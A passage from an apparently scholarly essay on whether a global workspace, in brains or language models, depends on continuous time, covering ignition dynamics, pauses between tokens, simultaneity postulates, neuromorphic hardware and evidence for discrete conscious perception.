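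Contents also compete to some extent. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two unrelated concepts, and both appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict (46% against 53%). When the model concentrated on a concept and a piece of arithmetic, the two shared a token much less often than chance would predict (9% against 29%). The share of trials in which the calculated answer appeared anywhere in the J-space also fell, from 95% to 72%. People usually have more difficulty with two tasks at once, and they cannot assign the tasks to alternate tokens. Still, a coarse rule that one content keeps another out fits the result for a concept and arithmetic, though not the result for two concepts.

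Even where a content lasts, the activity does not sustain itself from one token to the next. The first layer for each new token starts from that token's stored vector alone, and attention has to fetch everything else from the record of earlier tokens. Similarly, a person who checks a shopping list before picking up each item can have the right item in mind throughout without remembering the list. If someone erased the record, a standard transformer would immediately lose whatever the written tokens did not contain, whereas an ignited pool would stay active. A small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, seems to do much of this fetching for the J-space. When researchers planted a concept in the model and asked about it, switching off the 1% of heads that best relay J-space contents cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off other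 heads did not reduce it.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that human memory may sometimes work similarly, storing items in temporary changes to synapses and reactivating them when needed. If so, self-sustaining activity would not be the only way for a brain to keep content available, and the transformer's method would be less different from the brain's. But that method would correspond to memory around the workspace, not to ignition.

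It is therefore unsettled whether the order of layers or the order of tokens should count as the workspace's time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of contents, but they want more evidence that these form a single connected stream. They note that nobody yet has a mechanistic account of how information enters the J-space. They also say that if a language model is conscious at all, each pass through the layers might be conscious separately, or experience might extend across tokens. In the first case, content can stay in the workspace for at most one pass through the layers. In the second, it can last as long as the text continues, but only because attention restores it at each new token.

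## Speed, pauses and simultaneity

The order in which a language model computes layers and tokens does not determine how long each step takes. The model can write a token in a hundredth of a second or in an hour, stop between two tokens, or share a chip with other conversations, and still produce the same text. A brain cannot vary its timing in these ways and still produce the same result. Whether this difference matters for a global workspace depends on whether a workspace must match ignition's absolute durations, the ratios between them, or only the order of events.

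### A workspace that runs a thousand times slower

Suppose someone runs the 2005 workspace simulation so slowly that each simulated millisecond takes a second. At a medium level of arousal, a stimulus then has to last 15 seconds to cause ignition, and the ignited activity lasts three to five minutes. The order of the spikes and the ratios between the time constants stay the same.

The equation for the single pool shows why nothing inside the workspace changes. If s is time measured in units of the pool's time constant, so that s = t/τ, the equation becomes

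dr/ds = −r + S(wr + I(τs) − θ)

The time constant now appears only in the input. A slow pool therefore passes through the same rates as a fast one if its input slows by the same factor. In a model with many time constants, the ratios between them stay in the equations, but their common scale drops out in the same way.

Changing the ratio between time constants can change whether a pool ignites. With immediate feedback, the symmetrical pool ignites if an input of 4 lasts at least 0.82τ. If the feedback travels through a pathway with a time constant of 100τ, the input has to last about 82τ. The same input lasting 10τ would therefore ignite the pool with immediate feedback but not the one with slow feedback.

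Some designs don't need fixed timing ratios. If a sender held a content until every receiver confirmed its arrival, broadcast would work however slow the receivers were. Neurons don't wait for confirmation, so in a brain the ignited activity has to last long enough for the slowest receiver. Workspace theory's functional claims are that a content wins a competition, outlasts its stimulus and becomes available to many processes. These claims require the right causal order, but they require particular ratios only where the parts don't wait for one another. A system meant to ignite as a brain does also needs the ratios.

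Absolute duration matters once the workspace has to deal with the outside world. The words that Gaillard and colleagues flashed for 29 milliseconds would last only 0.029 milliseconds in the slowed model's time, far too little for ignition. *Rhythms of Consciousness* reports that the attentional blink affects a second stimulus that comes 180 to 500 milliseconds after the first. In the slowed workspace, that interval would be about three to eight minutes. Such a system could play chess by post but would be too slow to catch a ball. Even here, duration matters only through the ratio between the time constants of the workspace and those of the events it has to respond to.

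This requires every step to finish on schedule, which Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, call "true" real time. In "mean" real time, a whole run takes as long as the period it simulates, but individual steps can run late. Their model of a square millimetre of cortex produced about 25 spikes per 0.1-millisecond step on average, but peaks reached 55 spikes from excitatory neurons and 38 from inhibitory ones. A simulator built for the average would slow down or lose spikes at the peaks, and drift out of step with anything connected to it. Ignition is a surge of activity, so a simulated workspace might fall behind just when there is something to broadcast.

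### Stopping between two tokens

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers what pauses imply for language models. A model computes each token separately, so an operator can suspend the process after any token, use the hardware for something else, and resume later without changing the text. Pausing between two turns of a conversation or, in principle, in the middle of computing a token makes no difference to the text either. A brain, however, has to keep pace with the world, because a cat would catch a fleeing mouse whose brain stopped for a moment.

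Shanahan then asks whether such a system, if we spoke of it as conscious at all, could have anything like a stream of experience. The psychologist William James thought the present always includes some of what has just passed and what is about to come. He denied that human experience is a "string of bead-like sensations", each cut off from the rest. If it were, he wrote, consciousness would be like a glow-worm's spark, lighting only the point it is at.

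Shanahan resists the conclusion that an interruptible system could have only glow-worm moments. A language model computes each token from the whole conversation so far and is trained to predict what comes next, so both past and future bear on each step. He also doubts that there is always a fact to discover about how such systems experience time. People might come to call them conscious and still find that words for how time feels do not apply to them.

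Shanahan's stronger reason for doubting that ordinary talk of a stream fits these systems is that successive tokens do not resemble one another. An animal moves through a world of continuous paths and surfaces, so each moment is much like the last, and change stands out against this stable background. He compares human experience to a line of pearls that vary slightly, and a language model's to a necklace of randomly assorted colours. However, the comparison describes the model's input better than its internal contents. In the word lists that Gurnee and colleagues used, nearly a whole category could stay in the J-space while the individual words changed. Shanahan also limits his argument to chat models of early 2024, without images, tools or extended reasoning. A model that processes video receives successive frames that are nearly alike.

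Pausing a workspace changes nothing as long as the machine preserves its state, including its place in any sequence of random numbers. The same is true of a paused run of the 2005 simulation. The thresholds, the winners of competitions and the number of steps a content lasts stay the same. A pause can matter if the input changes in the meantime, as when an agent stops for an hour before buying a ticket and finds it gone.

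*Synaptic clock as a neural substrate of consciousness* (2020) argues that if consciousness consisted of separate points, the gaps between them would be empty and nothing could cross them, so consciousness must be continuous change. But the gap in a paused computation is not empty, because the stored state lasts through it and causes the next state. A defender of continuous time can correctly reply that the stored state does not change during the pause, whereas a brain state is always changing, but this difference does not explain why the workspace would work differently.

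*Causal Event Networks* (2014) asks what would happen to consciousness if a machine just like a brain ran in steps years apart. It proposes that consciousness needs a minimum density of sequential events, which would be a universal constant, and that the number of events in a sequence is limited. Together, these would set a maximum time over which consciousness could extend. For example, if the limit were 30 events and the minimum density 100 per second, the maximum would be 0.3 seconds. On this view, a slow enough machine would lose consciousness while its workspace carried on as before. The constant would be hard to find because the slowed machine would give the same reports as the fast one, only later.

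The best answer is that a workspace exists to guide an animal through a world that keeps changing. This is a good reason to expect evolved workspaces to run continuously, but it concerns what they are used for, not what makes something a workspace. The 2005 model ignited spontaneously, without a stimulus.

### Chord and Arpeggio

To see a red ball roll to the left is to be aware of a colour, a shape and a direction together. Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, asks whether all the physical ingredients of such a moment must be present at the same instant. He sets out two postulates, named after two ways of playing the notes of a chord:

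- *Arpeggio*: for every ingredient, there is a time within the window at which it is present.
- *Chord*: there is a time within the window at which every ingredient is present.

The window is the short period that counts as one moment of experience. If the colour is present only in the window's first millisecond, the shape only in the second and the direction only in the third, the moment satisfies Arpeggio but not Chord. Each postulate gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for experience, and Arpeggio adds that some experiences are spread out in this way.

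Suppose at most c parts of a system can be active at once and an experience needs n parts active together. Bennett proves that if n is greater than c, the system can never satisfy Chord, however long the window, though it can satisfy Arpeggio by going through the parts in turn. A strictly sequential processor has c = 1, so under Chord it could not support any experience that needs two or more parts active together.

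Whether this rules out a workspace on such a processor depends on what "active" means. Suppose a program updates 1,000 workspace units one after another. If a unit counts as active only while the processor is updating it, no two are ever active together. But if a unit counts as active whenever its rate is high, all 1,000 can be active at once after ignition, because the memory holds all their rates. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, proves that Arpeggio's condition guarantees Chord's if ingredients persist to the end of the window once they appear. Holding the rates in memory provides this kind of persistence.

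Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, use a definition closer to the second reading. They count an ingredient as active if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next computation. In their example, an agent with a name, a role and a rule about privacy might recall each one when asked separately, yet never have all three in its context when it chooses an action. Under this definition, a sequential processor could satisfy Chord, because the whole context is available even if the processor works through it one number at a time.

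Chord's defenders could insist on the stricter reading, in which a part must be doing something and not just holding a value. Brains would have trouble meeting that standard too. In the model that Rhodes and colleagues ran, about 25 of 77,169 neurons (roughly 0.03%) fire in any 0.1 milliseconds. If only firing counts as activity, the neurons that carry a content are rarely all active at one instant. If a silent neuron's voltage also counts, it is hard to see why a stored number should not.

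*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* strengthens Chord with a further requirement, that the parts be able to exchange signals in both directions within the window. This limits the size of a conscious system:

D ≤ κvθ

D is the system's diameter, v is the speed of its fastest signals and θ is the length of the window (in the pool equation, θ is a threshold). The factor κ is 1 if all signals go through a central hub and one half if every part exchanges signals directly with every other. With signals at 10 metres per second and a window of 20 milliseconds, a system with a hub could be at most 20 centimetres across. If the whole system ran a thousand times slower, v would fall and θ would rise by the same factor, so the size limit would stay the same. A sequential processor can also meet the exchange requirement if the window is long enough for each unit to affect the others and be affected in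 return, so the case against such a processor depends only on simultaneity.

Parallel chips weaken that case but do not remove it. A graphics processor carries out thousands of operations in the same clock tick, so c is much larger than 1. Bennett accepts that real machines are not perfectly sequential and that it is still an open question which physical scale of simultaneity matters. He points out that at any tick a data centre updates only a fraction of a language model's activity, which may be too little under Chord. But he does not say how many simultaneous contributors an experience would need, so the theorem does not yet settle the question for any actual chip.

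Operations that happen at the same time may not belong together, because clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many different chats (Shiller 2025, *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*). Shiller sees two coherent positions: many minds could be interwoven in one cluster, or there could be at most one. Either way, the number of operations per tick is a poor measure of how much of one workspace is active.

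Broadcast in the Conscious Turing Machine raises the same problem. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* requires all the machine's processors to receive the winning chunk simultaneously, but a sequential computer would deliver it to them at different physical times within one tick of the model. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* concludes that the machine would need special hardware under Chord but not under Arpeggio.

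Bennett's evidence for Chord comes mainly from studies of synchrony. In one experiment, distant brain areas briefly synchronised their fast rhythms when people saw a masked stimulus, but not when they missed it, although local activity was similar. During dreamless sleep, a magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a strong local response that does not spread. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports that synchrony differed in kind between detected and undetected touches, with fast rhythms falling below their baseline when a touch went undetected.

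These findings show that conscious perception goes with coordination between areas, but synchrony does not require simultaneity. Gaillard and colleagues found that visible words increased beta synchrony between 300 and 500 milliseconds (t = 7.12), while masked words produced no significant change. Their measure detects whether two sites keep a consistent phase relationship from trial to trial, so the sites count as synchronised even if one consistently lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, which is 12.5 milliseconds at 20 cycles per second. The sleep findings fit a requirement that areas affect one another, which could be met even if the ingredients were never all present at the same instant.

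So the evidence counts against treating scattered, unconnected events as one experience, but it does not favour Chord over a version of Arpeggio that adds an exchange of signals. Bennett takes Chord as his working hypothesis but writes that the findings do not prove it. He proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would look for windows of time when every ingredient occurs but never all at once, and check whether an independent marker of unified experience is still present. If the marker is present, Chord is wrong for that marker.

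### Inside a clock tick

A clocked chip is a continuous physical system. A common kind of memory cell contains two inverters connected in a ring. An inverter outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high, so each inverter pushes the other's output down. To a first approximation, the cell obeys the equations for two competing pools of neurons, with voltages in place of firing rates and a time constant of a tiny fraction of a nanosecond. Its two attractors stand for 0 and 1. Engineers also call a cell "metastable" when it lingers near the balance point between them. The clock leaves time for the voltages to settle before the next part of the circuit reads them.

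Each memory cell in a computer that simulates ignition is a small system with its own attractors. This does not give the workspace's variables continuous dynamics, because a cell's attractors represent binary digits, and a firing rate is a number stored across many cells. For example, when a counter goes from 7 to 8, its binary digits change from 0111 to 1000. If the three right-hand digits settle first, the voltages briefly form the pattern for 0, but nothing in the simulation has fallen to 0, because the mapping from voltages to rates applies only once the voltages have settled.

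Clock ticks are also much shorter than the steps of a model. Rhodes and colleagues describe an earlier run on SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small digital processors, in which each 0.1-millisecond step of the cortical model took 400,000 ticks. The run was 20 times slower than a brain, but its results agreed closely with the reference simulation for both single neurons and the whole network. A defender of continuous time can accept that every chip works continuously at this level, but has to claim that the workspace's own variables must do so too.

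### One cortical model on several kinds of chip

Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates networks of neurons, make that claim easier to examine. *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* explains that the main design choice is whether to build each neuron as a circuit or run it as software on a digital processor. In BrainScaleS-1, built in Heidelberg, the neurons are analog circuits whose voltages correspond to membrane voltages at every instant, and the spikes are digital pulses that can occur at any moment.

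Event-driven digital chips are more like ordinary computers than their name suggests. On SpiNNaker, a processor responds to a spike as soon as it arrives, but a timer triggers updates to the neurons' voltages at regular intervals. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) simulates a worm's nervous system on Intel's Loihi 2, which is also digital and event-driven.

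*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares runs of one model on many machines. The model represents the roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses under a square millimetre of cortex. A run counts only if its spike statistics match those of a reference simulation. The last row of the table comes from *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024), which uses a smaller version of the model because the full model does not fit on BrainScaleS-1.

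| Hardware | Neurons | Speed compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | about 77,000 | 20 times slower |
| Ordinary processors, 2018 | about 77,000 | 2.5 times slower |
| SpiNNaker with improved software, 2019 | about 77,000 | the same |
| Ordinary processors, 2022 | about 77,000 | 1.9 times faster |
| Graphics processor, 2023 | about 77,000 | 3.7 times faster |
| Reprogrammable digital chips, 2023 | about 77,000 | 20 times faster |
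| BrainScaleS-1 (analog), 2024 | 7,712 | 10,000 times faster |

Even among the digital runs, speed varies 400-fold. This is good evidence that absolute speed does not affect a network's internal statistics, although the model represents only a small patch of sensory cortex and does not ignite.

The analog chip runs in continuous time but does not preserve some of the ratios between time constants. Its circuits could not reproduce the model's short synaptic time constants, so Schmidt and colleagues lengthened them. They also used fewer, stronger connections and allowed for differences between circuits. Firing rates were comparable to those in a digital simulation of the adapted model, and the network stayed stable for a simulated year, which took 53 minutes to run. Changing the synaptic time constants could matter more in a workspace, because ignition depends on the ratio between them. A digital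 chip can keep that ratio, so a stepwise machine may preserve more of ignition's timing than a continuous one.

A chip's speed advantage can also shrink in use. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) used an analog chip called Spikey that runs 10,000 times faster than biology. The advantage fell to about 50-fold once the researchers counted the time to translate each network into chip settings and move data on and off the chip. Parallel hardware can also send its messages one at a time. In *A reconfigurable on-line learning spiking neuromorphic processor comprising 256 neurons*, the silicon neurons all operate at once, but their spikes leave the chip in sequence through a shared channel. If Chord applied to messages rather than voltages, this chip might fail it despite running in continuous time.

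Attractor networks provide a closer parallel to a workspace. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012) ran a 192-neuron version of a cortical memory model in software and on the Spikey chip. The original model can complete a partial pattern and reproduces the attentional blink. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) examined how analog hardware imperfections affect the same model. The model tolerated random errors in connection strength, but losing connections weakened the blink, and changing the shape of the synaptic signals strongly affected how long each attractor stayed active.

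For a fair comparison, a digital simulation would need the analog chip's measured time constants, connections and noise. Researchers could then give both systems the same faint, brief and competing inputs, and compare how often each ignites, which content wins and how long it lasts. If the simulation's results differed from the chip's, and the difference did not shrink with smaller time steps, that would be evidence that the workspace's functions depend on continuous time.

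## Whether human conscious access already comes in steps

Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that conscious perception comes in steps, perhaps a few per second, even though the neurons behind it change smoothly. If they are right, a machine with a workspace might need to match the brain only from one conscious episode to the next. Steps of a tenth of a second could then be short enough, although a neuron's voltage changes a great deal in that time.

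### Frames and rhythms

Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch reviewed the evidence for this old idea in 2003. They suggested that perception might stay constant within a "snapshot" of variable length, so that whether two events look simultaneous depends partly on when they fall in the brain's cycle. If snapshots lasted 100 milliseconds, two flashes 60 milliseconds apart would fall in the same snapshot 40% of the time and look simultaneous. Otherwise, they would appear one after the other. VanRullen and Koch did not think the evidence settled the matter, and *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes their surprise that such a basic question was still open.

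Some later evidence comes from illusions. When a light flashes beside a moving object, the flash seems to lag behind. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences of Discrete Sampling* (2018) explains this by proposing that perception is divided into moments of 100 to 150 milliseconds, and that people register only a moving object's final position in each moment. If a flash came 30 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond moment, people would see the object where it will be 70 milliseconds later. In another illusion, a spoked wheel seems to turn backwards. This happens on film because the camera samples the wheel at intervals, but people sometimes see it with a real wheel in steady light. VanRullen and colleagues found that the illusion was most common when the pattern repeated about ten times a second.

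The psychologist Peter White reviewed such findings in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White, 2018) and was not persuaded. He points out that even at the most effective speed, people saw the wheel reverse on no more than 30% of trials, and that they have to watch for at least 14 seconds before it reverses at all. With two wheels in view, one can reverse without the other. If the visual system took ten pictures a second, both wheels should be affected from the start.

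Recordings of brain rhythms raise a similar problem. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* describes an experiment in which people's detection of faint stimuli depended on the phase of a 7-cycle-per-second rhythm about 200 milliseconds before the stimulus appeared. But by VanRullen's own estimate, such effects explain only 10 to 20% of the variation in what people perceive. White concludes that attention strengthens and weakens rhythmically rather than switching on and off. VanRullen came to favour many rhythms at different rates in separate brain networks, so these studies do not supply a single frame rate for a workspace to copy.

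### Later events that change earlier ones

In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) argue that conscious perception comes in discrete episodes, but not at regular intervals. They argue that no fixed sampling rate, like a camera's, can explain what people perceive. People can see motion between two stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart, which a system sampling every 40 milliseconds would miss. Yet two discs shown about 40 milliseconds apart can look simultaneous. Herzog and colleagues therefore propose two stages. In the first, the brain analyses features such as colour, shape and duration almost continuously and without awareness. In the second, all the features become conscious at once.

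Their most striking example is the colour phi illusion. A disc of one colour appears briefly, followed by a disc of another colour in a different place. People see a single disc that moves and changes colour halfway. They cannot have seen the change before the second disc appeared, since nothing until then indicated its colour or position.

An experiment with *verniers*, pairs of vertical bars with a small sideways offset, measures how long this first stage can last. Researchers showed one vernier and then another with the opposite offset in the same place, for 60 milliseconds in total. People saw only one vernier, whose offset combined both. The researchers adjusted the offsets until people reported each direction equally often, then applied a magnetic pulse to the back of the head. The pulse made either the first or the second vernier dominate, depending on its timing, and it still had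 an effect 400 milliseconds after the verniers appeared. Herzog and colleagues infer that the conscious percept could not have formed before then. However, people answered afterwards, so the pulse might have changed their memory or judgement of a percept they already had.

*Spatiotemporal feature integration within discrete time windows provides evidence for discrete perception* (2018) reports a result that is harder to explain without boundaries between episodes. A vernier was followed by lines that seemed to stream away from it on both sides. An offset added to one of these lines up to 450 milliseconds later combined with the vernier's offset, even when people tried to keep the two apart. An offset at 330 milliseconds combined with the vernier's but not with a third offset at 490 milliseconds, although the second and third were much closer together in space and time.

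Herzog and colleagues suggest that an episode is complete, and a percept occurs, when processing reaches an attractor, and that all the processing before that stays unconscious. This resembles ignition, although they do not say that the attractor has to span the brain. They compare perception to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a crystal but changes its display only once a minute. Unlike the watch, the brain would update at irregular intervals, taking longer for a crowded football pitch than for a single dot.

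### Sliding windows and slow neurons

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (*In the interest of saving time*, 2018) accept that perception uses later information to interpret earlier events, but deny that this makes it discrete, because a window that slides forward continuously could also combine past and future. They also argue that a single conscious state cannot contain the experience of a disc being first in one place and then in another. So if the disc in colour phi passes through ten visible positions in 350 milliseconds, the brain would have to update what the person sees about 29 times a second.

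To find out whether neurons could do that, Fekete and colleagues used recordings of a monkey's primary visual cortex responding to brief patterns. From these they calculated how the same tissue would respond to a signal that switched abruptly between two levels. At 2 cycles per second, the calculated response had clear steps, but at 20 it was smooth. The calculation assumes that responses to successive stimuli add up. They concede that this may not hold, but cite work on cats suggesting that real responses can be even slower.

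In their reply, *Building perception block by block*, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) consider what a sliding window would contain when two discs appear in succession. At first it would contain only the first disc, then both, then only the second. People should therefore see a still disc, then motion, then another still disc, but they see only one moving disc. *Conscious active inference II*, which defends a quantum theory of consciousness, raises a similar objection based on masking, in which a later stimulus stops people from seeing an earlier one. It argues that a sliding window would let people see the first stimulus before the mask arrived.

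These replies succeed against a window that shows its contents as soon as they arrive, but they are less effective against a model that Fekete and colleagues describe. That model waits about 100 milliseconds, then estimates what was happening at each moment from what came before and after. If the wait were long enough to include the second disc, the model could produce smooth motion with no still disc at the start. The offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds would be harder for it to explain. A window long enough to join the first two offsets would also contain the last two, so the model would need some way to keep the last two apart.

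Doerig and colleagues respond to the objection about the speed of neurons by arguing that the brain can represent motion without changing. One unchanging state could mean "moving from left to right", much as one state can mean "red". They accept that the experience of motion would then only *seem* to extend in time, which many people will find hard to believe. A workspace theorist does not have to go so far, because ignition takes a quarter of a second or more to appear in recordings, so nobody expects 29 ignitions a second. Fekete and colleagues also object that signals take up to 20 milliseconds to pass between connected visual areas, which makes it hard for many areas to settle at once. A 20-millisecond delay takes up more than half the time available for each update at 29 updates a second, but only 8% at four. Their calculation for the visual cortex likewise rules out rapid switching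 more clearly than it rules out a few episodes a second.

Their objection from overlapping contents is harder to answer. A person may hear a voice, see a room and feel a chair all at once, and these contents change at different times. Even if every change were abrupt, the changes might not fall into steps shared by the whole experience. Workspace theorists can reply that only one content, or a few, occupies the workspace at a time, but then they must explain why experience seems so much richer.

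### The cognitive cycle in LIDA

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a software architecture that the computer scientist Stan Franklin developed with Baars and others as a working model of the global workspace. It represents thinking as a series of short, discrete *cognitive cycles*. In each cycle, an agent senses its situation, works out what most needs attention, broadcasts that content and chooses an action. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) estimates how long each phase takes in people performing simple tasks.

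| Phase | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 ms from the stimulus | Recordings inside the skull reveal an object's category by 100 ms, and magnetic pulses disrupt vision most at 80–100 ms |
| Understanding, until the broadcast starts | 200–280 ms from the stimulus | Recordings of when responses to seen and unseen stimuli diverge, including those of Gaillard and colleagues |
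| Action selection | 60–110 ms from the start of the broadcast | Differences between the times of successive events in decision experiments |

A whole cycle therefore takes 260 to 390 milliseconds. A later LIDA paper, *Embodied Intelligence*, gives a range of 200 to 500. The estimate for action selection is the least certain, because it depends on subtraction, sometimes between different experiments. For example, Madl and colleagues took an average reaction time of 279 milliseconds, subtracted 200 for the start of a burst of fast brain activity and 20 for the signal to reach the hand, and got about 60.

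The length of a LIDA cycle does not determine how often broadcasts occur, because cycles overlap. The agent can perceive one thing while it is still choosing a response to another. Its modules run in parallel, each at its own interval, and only the broadcast and the choice of action have to happen one at a time. In a simple agent that presses a button when a light turns green, the senses update every 20 simulated milliseconds, the feature detectors run every 30, and the processes that bring contents to the workspace run every 200.

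In LIDA, several events can trigger a broadcast. One coalition of contents may become active enough, or the combined activity of several may pass a separate threshold. If neither happens, LIDA broadcasts 200 milliseconds after the last broadcast began, so that less urgent contents can also be broadcast. LIDA therefore broadcasts in discrete episodes at irregular intervals, whereas the Conscious Turing Machine broadcasts a new winner at every tick.

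Madl and colleagues also used LIDA to answer evidence against discrete moments from an old experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport. He showed people a line that jumped upwards through 12 positions, followed by a blank screen for an equal time. The viewers adjusted the speed until all 12 lines seemed to be present together without moving. If perception came in separate moments of length M, they could see this when the whole cycle lasted M, but also when it lasted 2M, with full and empty moments alternating. People who started slow and sped up should therefore stop at about twice the cycle time of people who started fast and slowed down. But the average was 95.5 milliseconds for those who started slow and 81.4 milliseconds for those who started fast.

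The LIDA agent stopped at 96 milliseconds in both directions, even though its broadcasts are discrete. This happened because a LIDA episode can keep contents from the previous one. The match in absolute times is weak support, since Madl and colleagues had adjusted the agent's timing to human data. But the simulation shows that Allport's result rules out only moments that share no contents, so the experiment does not settle whether people have overlapping episodes or none.

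### Symbols in a continuous brain

If conscious contents are discrete, something has to produce them from smoothly varying activity. Dehaene and Naccache see symbolic thought as all-or-none behaviour in a continuous system. They suggest that the human workspace evolved a "quasi-symbolic language of thought", whose symbols people can combine into sentences, proofs and melodies. On this view, symbols are an addition to the workspace, and conscious access does not depend on them. In the lecture, Dehaene says that the basic mechanisms of access are similar in other animals, but that only humans have symbols they can combine without limit.

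Dehaene and Naccache point to the "spiky" activity of the J-space in Claude, where most values are small and a few are very large, as a possible sign of symbols in a continuous system. Statisticians measure spikiness with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. A unit that is either on or off, and on 5% of the time, has an excess kurtosis of about 15. The same unit would have a value of −2 if it were on half the time, although it would be just as discrete, and some smooth distributions have positive values. Spikiness is therefore better evidence that contents are rare than that they are all-or-none.

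The neuroscientist Tianming Yang makes the production of symbols the central event. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, divides the brain into two systems. System C handles perception and movement with graded activity in many parallel circuits. System D handles reasoning and language with discrete symbols, one operation at a time. Conscious access requires a translation T between them:

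T: N(x) → s

Here x is a state of System C, N(x) is the neighbourhood of similar states around it, and s is a single symbol. Many slightly different views of a dog map to the symbol for "dog". A second mapping, which Yang writes T⁻¹, goes from the symbol back to graded activity. It cannot recover the original view, so System C has to fill in the detail, as when someone imagines a dog. A content is consciously accessed when the brain has it in both formats at once. Yang's candidate mechanism for T is an attractor network that settles on one small group of active neurons.

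T is a many-to-one map, like the coarse-graining map g in the earlier equation. But a scientist can apply g to a brain from outside, while Yang's translation has to happen inside the brain, where other processes use its result.

Workspace theory, as Dehaene and his colleagues present it, treats ignition and broadcast as the decisive step, but Yang argues that broadcasting is a consequence of translation and is not enough by itself. Yang predicts that people would be unable to report content if activity spread across frontal and parietal cortex while its code stayed graded. The change to a categorical code should also appear earlier and more sharply in the temporal lobe than in frontal areas. In highly practised tasks such as reading one's own language, the change should still occur even when the late brain wave associated with ignition is weak.

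Researchers could test the central claim by comparing brain responses to many examples of each category. When people consciously perceive the examples, differences within a category should shrink between System C and System D, while differences between categories should remain or grow. When people miss the same stimuli, this should happen less or not at all. The two-peaked responses to sounds at the threshold of hearing do not test this prediction, because they concern whether a sound enters the workspace. A sound could enter all at once and still have a graded code for its pitch.

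People can also turn a dial to match a shade of blue they have no name for, so conscious access evidently preserves some graded detail. Yang can reply that System C holds the detail while a cruder symbol makes it accessible. But then the detail is part of what the person can report, so the symbol alone does not capture the conscious content.

Yang describes language models as very large continuous systems that imitate humans' symbolic output. The experiment with blended country names complicates this description, because Claude's middle layers turned a smooth mixture into a nearly categorical choice. This collapse may not be enough for a System D, which Yang also expects to use sparse codes and form new symbols from experience. Otherwise, language models have more of a System D than Yang allows.

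### From one episode to the next

Even if conscious contents change in discrete episodes, a machine that ignored what happens between episodes could fail to match those contents. On Herzog and colleagues' account, a person who has just been shown two verniers has no percept of either for some time. The percept that then forms depends on both offsets, so two people with the same conscious contents during that time can go on to have different percepts. A rule that uses only conscious contents cannot predict which percept each person will have. The coarse description must therefore also include unconscious processing, in enough detail to preserve differences of a few milliseconds in the stimulus.

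That processing does not have to be continuous. A program could store each stimulus's arrival time as a number, much as Herzog and colleagues think the brain labels a flash as having lasted 50 milliseconds. Long steps are riskier for the competition that determines what ignites. If τ is 10 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond step gives h = 10, but the Euler rule for the single pool loses its stable states at about h = 2.4. A program with such long steps would need a different rule that directly computes the result of 100 milliseconds of competition.

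A stack of layers could supply a rule of this kind, since it can stand in for a recurrent network, as the unrolled pool did. *Time consciousness* notes that Doerig and other defenders of discrete perception used this equivalence in their "unfolding argument" against some theories of consciousness. Both networks receive an input and later give an output, and they differ only in how they compute it. If perception works in separate episodes, it is natural to compare the networks by their inputs and outputs. But Herzog and colleagues expect processing to take longer to settle for harder scenes, so the stack would have to be deep enough for the hardest scene.

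The episodes may also lack clear boundaries. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's view that contents either enter the workspace fully or not at all with Daniel Dennett's view that contents can be more or less "famous" in the brain. In some visual illusions, for example, one object looks smaller than another, yet people open their fingers equally wide to grasp either. Information about the true size guides the hand but not the verbal report. Schwitzgebel regards the dispute as unsettled. If Dennett is right, a content could reach different processes at different times, and an episode would have no single starting moment.

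Even if entry is all-or-none, it does not require a clock. The noisy pool of neurons jumps between two states at irregular times, although the equation describing it has no time steps. A process with regular steps can also change gradually, as when a face fades in during a film shown at a fixed frame rate.

Researchers could test for a clock by measuring when ignition occurs. If episodes could begin only at the ticks of a 100-millisecond clock, identical stimuli would trigger ignition after delays that varied by up to 100 milliseconds, depending on when in the cycle they arrived. Ignition would cluster at one phase of some brain rhythm, for weak and strong stimuli alike. If an episode instead begins whenever processing reaches an attractor, the delay should increase smoothly as stimuli get weaker. A rhythm could still make ignition more or less likely, as it did in the 2005 simulation, without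 restricting it to fixed moments.
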